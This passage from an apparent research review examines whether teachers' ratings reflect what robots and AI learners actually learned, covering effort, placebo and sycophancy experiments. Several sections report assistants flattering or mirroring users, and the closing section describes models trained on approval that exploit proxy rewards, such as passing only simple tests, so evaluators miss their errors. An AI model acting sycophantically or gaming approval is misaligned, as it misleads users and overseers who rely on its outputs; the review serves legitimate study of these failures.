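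Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, provide the most useful comparison, because they tested three methods on the same 25 people and measured both accuracy and effort. CRED generates new surroundings as well as new paths when choosing preference questions. One baseline drew random paths in randomly altered surroundings. The other based its questions on the current best estimate of the reward function. Participants answered six questions per task with each method, for a robot arm moving over a table and for a delivery robot crossing a town. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, so the correct reward function was known. To measure ease, they reused, word for word, a questionnaire item that Bıyık and colleagues had used seven years earlier.

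In the table below, accuracy is the correlation between the learned function's rewards and the assigned function's rewards. All figures are medians.

| Method | Accuracy, table | Accuracy, delivery | Workload (lower is better) | Ease (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random paths | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

CRED ranked first on every measure. Its advantages were significant in Wilcoxon signed-rank tests corrected for multiple comparisons, except for its higher accuracy than random paths in the table task. This is good evidence that one method can be both easier for teachers and more accurate.

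Of the two baselines, random paths taught the robot more accurately in both tasks, but participants found them harder to compare and more work. The likely reason is that random paths do not have to reach any goal, which makes them varied and informative but hard to interpret. A researcher who had tested only these two methods and trusted the ratings would have picked the less accurate one. Tung and colleagues discuss only the comparisons with CRED, so the difference between the baselines could be due to chance. It still shows that a more accurate method can be harder to use when the questions that teach the robot most are unpleasant to answer.

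In a study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people rated clips of simulated robots, giving 100 ratings for each task they took on. They then reported an average workload of 2.05 and a success rating of 4.86 out of 7. The researchers trained two algorithms on the same ratings, and one led to clearly better behaviour than the other (p < 0.006). Since both learned from the same session, the success rating applies equally to both. The study tested only one way of giving feedback, so the low workload figure can't show that rating clips is easier than, say, comparing them.

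None of the procedures in these four studies includes showing participants the behaviour that resulted from their teaching before they filled in the questionnaire. That is reasonable for questions about effort, but not for the performance item in the workload index.

### Condition averages and individual teachers

The recent studies offer modest support for ratings, since methods that people find easier often teach the learner better. Plausible reasons include fewer wrong answers and more informative feedback. But a developer usually needs to know whether a particular teacher's high rating means that teacher's learner is more likely to be right.

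Averages can't answer this. Suppose three people teach with an old method and three with a new one:

| Teacher | Method | Rating (1–7) | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 3 | 60% |
| 2 | Old | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | Old | 5 | 40% |
| 4 | New | 5 | 90% |
| 5 | New | 6 | 80% |
| 6 | New | 7 | 70% |

The average rating rises from 4 to 6 and average accuracy from 50% to 80%, so a paper could truthfully report that the new method is better on both measures. But within each method, more satisfied teachers had less accurate learners, which could happen if the most satisfied teachers checked least. The correlation across all six people is +0.38, but only because of the difference between the methods, so researchers have to calculate it within each method. In studies where everyone tries both methods, they can also check whether the people whose ratings rose the most had the learners that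 improved the most.

None of the seven papers reports such a correlation. Huang and colleagues come closest, since they calculated the gap between belief and performance for each teacher. But they report averages, and the average gap would be zero if half the teachers overestimated the learner by 0.4 and the other half underestimated it by 0.4.

Most of these studies are also too small to measure the correlation well. With 11 people, it would have to reach about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. With the 25 people in the CRED study, 0.40 would be enough, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.69, so the rating could be anything from nearly useless to fairly good. The CRED data would still be worth examining, especially for the best-guess method in the table task, where the middle half of participants spanned 0.88 in accuracy. Some had taught the robot well and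 others had taught it very little. With CRED itself, the middle half spanned only 0.01, which is almost no variation in accuracy to compare with the ratings.

For Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues published each person's landing rate but only group averages for workload. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the one successful person in the control group felt more successful than the four whose agents never reached the pad.

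## Experiments on fluency, effort and expectation as sources of high ratings

The teaching studies compare whole methods, so it is hard to tell why teachers rate one more highly. Other experiments change a single feature, such as the length of an explanation, and keep the thing being rated the same, so better quality can't explain a rise in ratings. Most of this work comes from psychology and research on how people use computers. Hardly any of it involves teaching a machine, so it is better evidence that a feature can inflate ratings than of how much it inflates them in a teaching study.

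### Longer explanations and assertive wording

It is much easier to see that an answer is long and confident than to check whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people use length and confidence as a shortcut for judging correctness. They had language models answer exam or trivia questions and explain each answer in nine ways, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Each of the 179 participants saw 40 questions, with one version of the explanation for each, and estimated the probability that the model was right.

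People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation, although the answers and their accuracy did not change. The extra words also did not help people spot mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.50. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the barest ones, and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, reached 0.75 to 0.78.

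If people approve an answer once their confidence passes some level, longer explanations raise both t and f. Approval then rises while p stays the same, and the ratings are still a poor guide to which answers are right.

These participants had difficulty checking the answers. On the multiple-choice questions they usually accepted the model's answer, and when they overrode it they were right only 33% of the time. An owner watching a cup pass over a laptop has much better evidence. Length is more likely to affect ratings when the learner describes in writing what it has learned and the teacher cannot quickly test the description. A hundred words about protecting electronics could then earn a higher rating than "keep 30 cm from the laptop", even if the learner had the same reward function in both cases.

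In an earlier study of tone, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers, told to check claims on Google or Wikipedia, marked factual errors, and the three researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

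| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most errors, and crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Even if every mark was justified, the crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the errors in authoritative answers and at most 57% in cautious ones. For the authoritative tone, f would then be at least 0.91.

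The models are long out of date, and the comparison doesn't isolate tone, since cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased. But the gap is large, and it fits with what Steyvers and colleagues found when they kept the answers the same. Their participants were more confident when an explanation included "I am sure" than when it included "I am not sure", although the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to whether the model was right.

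### Effort that makes people value the result

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, predicts that a long and tiring lesson can make the teacher think better of the result, even if it also annoys them. The theory holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs conflict. Someone who has worked hard for a poor result can ease the discomfort by deciding that the result is not so poor, which psychologists call effort justification.

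Aronson and Mills, in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), tested the idea on 63 college women who had signed up for group discussions on the psychology of sex. To join, a third had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. Another third read a few milder words, and the rest had no test. All the women then listened to the same recording, believing it to be their new group's live discussion. The recording was deliberately dull, with speakers who mumbled and contradicted themselves.

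The women rated the discussion and its participants on 17 scales, with a combined maximum of 255. The average was 195.3 after the severe test and 171.1 after the mild one (p < 0.05), a difference of about 0.73 standard deviations. If teaching works the same way, teachers who struggled most could overrate a bad learner most.

The evidence for this classic result is weaker than its fame suggests. The severe test was more explicit as well as more unpleasant, so it may have made the topic more interesting. In *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, Kamau (2013) repeated the experiment with 70 people and also varied whether they received a reward after the test. The severe test did not make people identify with the group more than the mild one did, and there were no significant effects on ratings of the discussion.

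People also overvalue things they have made. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, had some students assemble a plain storage box and others inspect an identical prebuilt one. Both groups then bid on the box under rules that gave them no reason to bid more or less than it was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average and non-builders $0.48 (p < 0.05).

A second experiment, with origami, is closer to the difference between a teacher's rating and an outsider's. People bid $0.23 for frogs and cranes they had folded themselves, while others bid $0.05 for the same objects. Outsiders bid $0.27 for work by experienced folders, so the makers valued their own amateur work almost as highly as other people valued experts' work. Another 14 students folded cranes, bid $0.19 on average and guessed that a typical student would bid $0.21. They seem to have believed that the cranes were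 worth that much to anyone, and not just to themselves for sentimental reasons.

This effect depended on success. People who built a Lego set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's, but the difference was no longer significant if they had to take it apart. Labour also didn't raise people's valuations when they failed to finish. This suggests that teachers' ratings are most likely to be inflated when a lesson ends in apparent success. A final demonstration with the laptop in its usual place could therefore inflate the owner's rating further, by giving them a completed job to be proud of.

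Sun and Sundar had people set up a robot themselves. Tsumura and Yamada (2023) report in *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* that these people tended to rate both the robot and the interaction more favourably. A sense of ownership and accomplishment raised ratings, while the perceived cost of the process lowered them. In their own experiment, Tsumura and Yamada found that assembling a Lego robot increased people's empathy for it. Both experiments are more relevant to value learning than experiments with storage boxes, but setting up a robot doesn't teach it anything about its owner.

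It is also unclear whether more work leads to a higher rating or whether doing any of it is enough. Tsumura and Yamada describe a study by Marsh and colleagues in which the amount of effort made no difference to how much five- and six-year-olds overvalued their own creations. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, found in three experiments with 651 people that creators felt less connected to work they had made with AI, and ruled out effort justification as the explanation. If attachment to a learner has similar causes, the number of corrections a teacher made may be a poor predictor of how inflated the rating is.

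None of these experiments varied how hard it was to teach a learner while keeping what it had learned the same, as a direct test would. Love, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Communication with a Conversational Teachable Agent*, came closest, although they were mainly interested in how much the teachers themselves learned. Forty-six adults taught two virtual pupils about rocks, for up to 20 minutes each. They taught one, Alpha, by clicking on sentences in an article, and the other, Gamma, by typing the information, ideally in their own words. To stop Alpha from seeming cleverer, the researchers programmed it to act as if it had not understood 20% of the sentences.

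Right after each session, participants rated Gamma as more effort to teach than Alpha (3.71 against 3.49, p = 0.02) and less enjoyable (3.25 against 3.61, p = 0.04). They liked the easier pupil more, contrary to what effort justification would suggest. This preference did not last: in a direct comparison at the end, 50% preferred teaching Gamma and 46% preferred Alpha. For a future session, 52% would choose Gamma and 33% Alpha.

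Love and colleagues suggest that effort has less influence on reported enjoyment after some time. But the final survey also differed in asking participants to choose between the two pupils instead of rating each one. Moreover, 57% of participants thought Gamma had been more helpful for their own learning, and they may have wanted that benefit again. The study cannot show whether effort inflates judgments of a learner, because enjoyment is not a judgment of what the pupil knows. The pupils also had not had equal teaching, since participants made an average of 19.2 attempts to teach Alpha and 12.4 to teach Gamma.

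### Expectations raised by a sham system

Medical researchers compare new drugs with sugar pills because patients can feel better simply from believing in a treatment. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested for the same effect in software. Participants rearranged letters to spell words. The researchers told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, and another that it would use their heart rate and emotions, read through a webcam. A third group expected no adjustment. No AI was running, and everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

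The researchers recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255, excluding the others mainly for failing questions about the instructions. People who believed the AI was responding to their mistakes expected to do better than the group that expected no help (p = 0.001), and rated their performance more highly afterwards (p = 0.022). The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Actual scores (68% to 71%) and reported workload were similar in all three groups.

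In a second experiment, with 100 recruits and 75 people in the analysis, everyone attempted 40 puzzles with the sham webcam system and 40 without it. This time people believed the webcam story and expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 either way. After the puzzles, their ratings fell by a similar amount in both conditions, so they still rated the sham system higher (p < 0.001) and believed that the AI had helped.

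In the first experiment, people who rated their performance more highly tended to have solved more puzzles (the correlation was 0.40), but comparing the groups' ratings still gave the wrong result about which had done better. An evaluation of two learners could fail in the same way. Even if satisfied teachers within each group tended to have better learners, a more impressive description of one learner could still distort the comparison between groups.

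These participants were rating their own performance, not what a system had learned about them. Kosch and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to teaching, in which Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for choosing what appeared in a social media feed. The system made no use of the preferences people expressed through the settings, but having the settings increased their satisfaction with the system.

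Blind comparisons, such as those by Bıyık and colleagues, guard against the effect of expectation on ratings. That effect can occur when a study introduces one learner as intelligent and adaptive and the other as a simple baseline.

### Preferring the system with more missed errors

A good impression of a system can also change how carefully people check it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a given percentage. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer and supported it with either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the main condition, 65 people used both versions.

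Most participants preferred the ingredient lists to the photographs (63%) and trusted them more (65%). When the AI was right, participants answered about equally well with lists (81%) and photographs (78%). When it was wrong, they answered 48% of the questions correctly with lists and 63% with photographs (p = 0.01). Each question had only two possible answers, so a wrong answer in these cases meant accepting the AI's mistake, which gives a false positive rate of 0.52 with lists and 0.37 with photographs. Choosing a design from the questionnaire would have meant choosing the one with which people accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

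Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people avoided the effort of checking the ingredient lists and may have taken the more demanding explanations as a sign of competence. The preference also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, which forced them to study the explanations. Of these, 62% preferred the photographs, although predictions were equally accurate with both versions.

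*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. These designs made people decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and choose a replacement. When the AI had missed the right ingredient, people found it 8% of the time with the immediate suggestions and 27% of the time with the designs that made them pause. People working without AI found it 49% of the time.

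Careful checking mattered most on the questions where the AI was wrong, and on those questions higher trust and preference ratings correlated with worse performance. The correlations may partly reflect differences between the designs, and they can't establish that trust caused the errors.

The participants in both experiments were using an AI's advice, not teaching it, but a teacher deciding whether to correct a learner's output has a similar job. The researchers also knew the right answer to every question. The results probably apply best to facts that a teacher could check with some effort. They are less informative about matters of pure taste, where the teacher knows the right answer without working it out.

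### Why workload is an ambiguous score

Evaluations usually favour methods that teachers rate as low in workload on a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX. But teachers may report low workload because the questions are clear, which also helps them avoid mistakes, or because they have stopped checking and so miss mistakes.

The 2021 experiment found evidence of both. People who rated the task as more difficult on the questionnaire did worse when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they were better at finding the ingredient it had missed.

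Whether a lower workload goes with better or worse judgment depends on how often the learner is wrong. Suppose a careful teacher approves 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, while a relaxed teacher, who does less work, approves 97% and 80%. If the learner is right 95% of the time, the relaxed teacher judges 93% of outputs correctly and the careful teacher 89%. If the learner is right only 60% of the time, the relaxed teacher judges 66% correctly and the careful teacher 82%.

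Average ratings can also hide the difference. People found the right ingredient after an AI error more than three times as often when the design made them pause, but their average difficulty ratings were almost identical (2.84, against 2.86 for immediate suggestions).

High effort can also change how teachers rate the learner itself. A sense of accomplishment may raise the rating and irritation may lower it, as in the experiment by Sun and Sundar. If the two effects cancel out, average satisfaction will look unaffected by effort even though many individual ratings have changed. It would help to ask teachers about accomplishment and irritation separately, and to include some outputs that the researchers know are wrong. A drop in workload is an improvement if teachers still catch these errors.

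### Controls for a teaching study

Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing a new system with both a sham version and an ordinary baseline. Their 2022 search of a large computing library found only four studies with a sham control. In a teaching study, a sham learner would have the same introduction as the real one, ask similar questions and react in the same way, but it would not use the answers. At the end, it could perform what the real learner had learned from a different teacher.

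Suppose the average rating is 4.0 for the baseline, 5.2 for the sham learner and 5.6 for the real one. A study without the sham would report a gain of 1.6 points, but only 0.4 points of that come from learning from this particular teacher. The other 1.2 come from the description, the experience of being asked, and anything else the sham and real learners share.

The control works only if teachers want different things. If everyone wants the cup about 30 centimetres from the laptop, behaviour learned from someone else will also be right, and a high rating for the sham will be accurate. Researchers could avoid this by assigning some teachers a distance of 10 centimetres and others 50. If those assigned 50 still rated a robot that kept only 10 as highly as one that had learned from them, researchers could not use their ratings to tell whether the robot had learned the preference. Researchers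 would also need to explain the sham to participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data, as Kosch and colleagues did.

Keeping effort equal is harder, because needing fewer corrections is itself an advantage of a method. One solution is to run two comparisons. In the first, each method takes as long as it normally would, and researchers report the workload. In the second, teachers using either method answer the same number of equally difficult questions before rating the learner.

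The missing direct test would need only one learner. Researchers would randomly assign people to make 10 or 40 corrections, then show everyone the same final behaviour, prepared in advance. A difference in ratings could then come only from the process of teaching. If effort has as large an effect as Aronson and Mills found, about 30 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect is half that size, the study would need almost 120 per group, far more than most robot-teaching studies recruit.

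When learners explain themselves in words, researchers can give every explanation the same format, length and tone. They need a similar check on how robots move and signal. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Garcia and colleagues in which an animation raised people's ratings of a system that performed no better, or even worse.

However, matching the style too strictly would remove useful information. Steyvers and colleagues also selected, from the data they already had, the cases where "I am sure" and "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases. A fair comparison can therefore keep statements of confidence, provided they come from the learner's own estimates and each learner uses the same words for the same level of confidence.

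## Experiments that vary how agreeable an assistant is

Two learners that explain themselves at the same length and in the same tone may still differ in how readily they agree with the teacher. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a person where an independent judgment would differ. It is harder to control than length because agreement is often correct in value learning. A good learner accepts the distance an owner prefers, but it should object if the owner is wrong about how far coffee splashes, and the owner may like it less for objecting.

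Training on approval can make a model sycophantic, and stored preference data contain signs of the same tendency. In the experiments in this section, however, researchers mostly used instructions to set how agreeable the assistant was. Participants wanted advice, feedback or conversation and were not teaching an assistant their values, but the experiments are relevant because they collected the same kinds of ratings that teaching studies rely on.

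### One model with four personas

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with three personas and a baseline that had no persona instructions. The objective persona was told to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The soft-sycophantic persona was told to look for ways the user might be right and disagree only gently. The hard-sycophantic persona was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy and give way when the user pushed back.

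The researchers first ran all four on published benchmarks. In one, a scripted user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. In another, the model read the same quarrel as told by each side, and the researchers counted how often it found both narrators blameless. The table compares these results with satisfaction in the first user study. The last column shows how much more satisfied users were than with the objective persona, on a five-point scale after statistical adjustment.

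| Persona | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Found both sides blameless | Extra satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% | 0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% | 0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% | 0.52 |

General knowledge was almost the same for all four, so the instructions changed how firmly the model kept to its answers, not how much it knew.

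Each of the 200 people in the first user study talked to one randomly assigned persona about three policy proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the baseline. The objective persona also got lower ratings for respectfulness than each of the others, and lower ratings for trust than the baseline (3.73 against 4.26).

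Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between personas. They lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline, although the overall test narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056). Losing confidence can be a sign of useful criticism, but it may also be unpleasant enough to lower a rating. These proposals have no answer key, so the study can't show whether the lost confidence was justified.

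In the second study, another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from their assigned persona at least twice and then revised. A language model that did not know the persona graded the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by an average of 0.34 points with the objective persona and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one, but final quality did not differ detectably between personas after adjusting for the first draft (p = 0.959). The confidence intervals make it unlikely that any persona differed from the baseline by much more than 0.2 points. As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, the emails may have been too easy for better feedback to make much difference.

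Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in scripted arguments about facts and satisfaction in real conversations about policy, so they say they cannot tell whether people would prefer less accurate answers within a single conversation. Their prompts also changed agreement and warmth together, so participants may have disliked the objective persona's disagreement, its manner or both.

Accuracy under pressure was 51 points lower with the hard-sycophantic persona than with the baseline, but satisfaction was only about 0.12 lower, which was not a significant difference. Satisfaction ratings would therefore have given a developer almost no basis for choosing between the two.

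### Why more sycophancy earned no higher ratings

Neither sycophantic persona scored higher than the baseline on satisfaction, trust or respect. One likely reason is that the baseline was already agreeable. On a benchmark of opinions about language research, its answers matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The objective persona's answers matched 54.8% of the time and the hard-sycophantic persona's 89.5%. An average satisfaction of 4.41 out of 5 also leaves little room for improvement.

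People may also dislike flattery once it becomes obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people rate replies to someone describing a conflict at work or in private life, with five levels of reply from critical to effusive. Participants trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies more than critical ones and rated them as more competent, but both ratings fell as the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth mostly followed a similar pattern, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again at the most effusive level. Participants read a series of replies about other people's problems, which probably made flattery easier to spot than in a single conversation about their own.

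If this pattern holds more widely, ratings can guard against gross flattery and still penalise a learner for being properly critical.

### Separating agreement from warmth

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and compliments independently. Their 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with an assistant that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced position, and either complimented them or kept a neutral tone. When the assistant gave compliments, adapting its opinion made it seem less authentic, and participants trusted it less. Adapting made it seem more authentic and increased trust when its tone was neutral. Removing the compliments from an agreeable learner may therefore make its ratings more misleading, because teachers lose the cue that would have made them suspicious.

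Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, also varied both support and friendliness. They asked 804 people to imagine being the narrator in a dispute where online readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either supported or criticised the narrator, in a friendly or machine-like style. Participants rated supportive replies about 9% higher in quality, and these replies raised their belief that they were in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale. The friendly style did not affect that belief.

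Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live assistant. One assistant took the user's side, and the researchers instructed the other to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, whatever the user had done. Participants again rated the quality of the assistant that took their side about 9% higher, and they described the two assistants as objective or fair about equally often. The study therefore compares two slanted assistants, and nobody had established who was right in the conflicts.

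Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral assistant and gave all their assistants the same instructions on tone. In one of their studies, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than those who chose the others to say that their chosen assistant "understood me best", but not detectably more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

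The assistants may still have differed in warmth. To make the neutral assistant, the researchers used a second step that removed validating language from its replies, which could have made it seem colder.

In another of their studies, 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one was rated higher for emotional support, for recognising people's strengths and for giving them certainty, but the ratings for practical advice and new perspectives hardly differed. A questionnaire's vulnerability to sycophancy can therefore depend on what it measures. In many teaching studies, teachers rate whether the learner understood them, as they did on Losey and colleagues' four-item scale. A learner that talks could raise that score just by agreeing with the teacher.

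### Satisfaction and mistakes in the same task

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured satisfaction and success in the same sessions. Twenty-four students with a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two short programs, each with four planted errors. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Before starting, they wrote down what they thought was wrong. They also rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program before and after using the chatbot.

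The researchers scored each repaired program by its F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of correct cases that are flagged. On a scale where 0% is the original program and 100% is one with all four errors fixed, students improved by 49.3% on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). Students' confidence in beliefs that had been wrong shifted towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.028) but did not change detectably with the sycophantic one (p = 0.77). The number of correct beliefs students ended up with did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

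Yet ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly, and 17 of the 24 students noticed no difference related to sycophancy. Several blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had performed worse because their own questions were uninformed. Teachers who similarly blame themselves for a failed lesson may not lower the learner's rating.

The less sycophantic chatbot correctly told one student that the program was overfitting, meaning that it fitted its training data too closely to work well on new cases. The student did not believe the chatbot, ignored its suggested fix and gave it a low rating for reliability. In the approval formula, this is a loss of t, because the output was right and the user disapproved.

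The ratings were still somewhat informative. Students were more likely to agree that their program had improved after using the less sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.04), and they could base this answer on performance figures shown on the screen. The result is tentative because it comes from one of eight questions put to only 24 people.

The chatbots probably differed more than they would in ordinary use. A separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, which made the less sycophantic one unusually good at correcting them. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own theories instead of open questions. With so few participants, the lack of significant differences in helpfulness does not show that students liked the two chatbots equally.

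### Advice that is slanted but still useful

In contrast, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that ordinary sycophantic advice improved decisions on average. The experiment covered 1,510 people, 30 tasks and 10,019 conversations. The tasks included investing money, estimating taxes, sharing money with a stranger and judging a public policy. Each participant completed ten tasks, stating which way they were leaning before each decision. They then decided either without help or after talking to a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic version.

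Of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised, 62% supported the way the user was leaning. If people had taken these at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers in a separate survey predicted. Instead, the two groups ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot, which is roughly a fifth of the original gap of about one standard deviation. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.05).

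In the more sycophantic version's responses, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning. This version also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. The gap between the two groups was not detectably different with this version than without a chatbot. Sycophancy therefore seems to have removed much of the benefit of the advice without pushing the groups further apart.

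Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some slant and allow for it. Consistent with this, the baseline brought opposing choices closer together among people who use AI at least weekly than among less frequent users (p = 0.02). But closer choices aren't necessarily more correct, because two people deciding how much money to give away may have good reasons to remain far apart.

Participants in this experiment slightly preferred the better adviser. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful (p < 0.01) and 0.03 points less enjoyable (p < 0.05). The experiment included about 5,000 conversations with each version. A teaching study with 25 people would have had almost no chance of detecting such small differences.

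### How mirroring can pass for learning

A learner can make teachers more confident without flattering them by choosing examples that match what the teachers already think. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot supplied another sequence. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" and then sees 8-10-12 cannot tell that the guess is too narrow.

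When the chatbot presented random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% did (p < 0.001), and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot instructed to confirm every guess. Adding an instruction to praise participants did not lower the success rate further. The rate was 11.8%, and with groups of about 100, the difference could be due to chance.

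Batista and Griffiths also show that this can happen to people who reason perfectly about evidence but don't know how the chatbot selected it. The same calculation applies to a teacher checking a learner. Suppose owners think there is a 60% chance that a robot has learned to avoid the laptop and a 40% chance that it has learned to avoid the edge of the desk. Each owner names one rule, and 60% name the laptop. The robot then chooses demonstrations to match the named rule. Each demonstration has an 80% chance of fitting that rule and a 20% chance of fitting the other. If four of five demonstrations fit the named rule, an owner who named the laptop becomes 99% sure of that rule, and an owner who named the edge becomes 98% sure of theirs.

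Sixty percent of the owners are now nearly certain of one rule and 40% of the other, the same proportions as at the start. Each owner counted the demonstrations as new evidence, but they only repeated the owner's own guess, so what the robot had learned did not affect the calculation.

Still, mirroring is harder to criticize in value learning than in a number puzzle, because what people say they want is usually good evidence of what they want, and a learner that repeats it will often be right. Some students in the debugging experiment noticed the limits of mirroring. Bo and colleagues summarize their remarks as saying that the sycophantic chatbot "does what you say you want" while the other "figures out what you actually want".

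Suppose a teacher chooses between two options in each case, and the option they state is the one they would want on reflection 80% of the time. A learner that always repeats the teacher's statement is right 80% of the time. A second learner is right in 95% of the cases where the statement is accurate and 70% of those where it isn't, or 90% overall. It contradicts the teacher in 18% of cases. If the teacher approves every answer that matches their statement and half of those that contradict it, the first learner gets 100% approval and the second gets 91%.

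The mirror's false positive rate is 1, because it makes only mistakes that the teacher has just made. Comparing its answers with the teacher's statements would not reveal these mistakes either, since the two would always match. The mirror would do much worse on new cases the teacher had not yet commented on. It would have to guess, and with two equally likely options it would be right half the time.

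## Experiments that train a model on approval and check it against right answers

The personas in the last section flattered people because researchers told them to. Developers who train on ratings give no such instruction, so researchers need a different experiment to test whether training alone makes a learner's mistakes harder to catch. The tasks must have an answer key, and people must judge the learner's wrong outputs from before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024, and other researchers have since built on it and disputed it.

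### A reading task and a programming task

Wen and colleagues compared correctness, ratings from people with limited time, and the training reward, an automatic proxy for those ratings. They tested whether a model that exploits the proxy also misleads people whose ratings were not used to train it.

In the reading task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average.

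The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained the reading model separately with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to predict people's judgments of answers and arguments about the same kind of passage. The general one was trained to predict the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for programming. A pilot study had found that people checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the problem's two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' ratings, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

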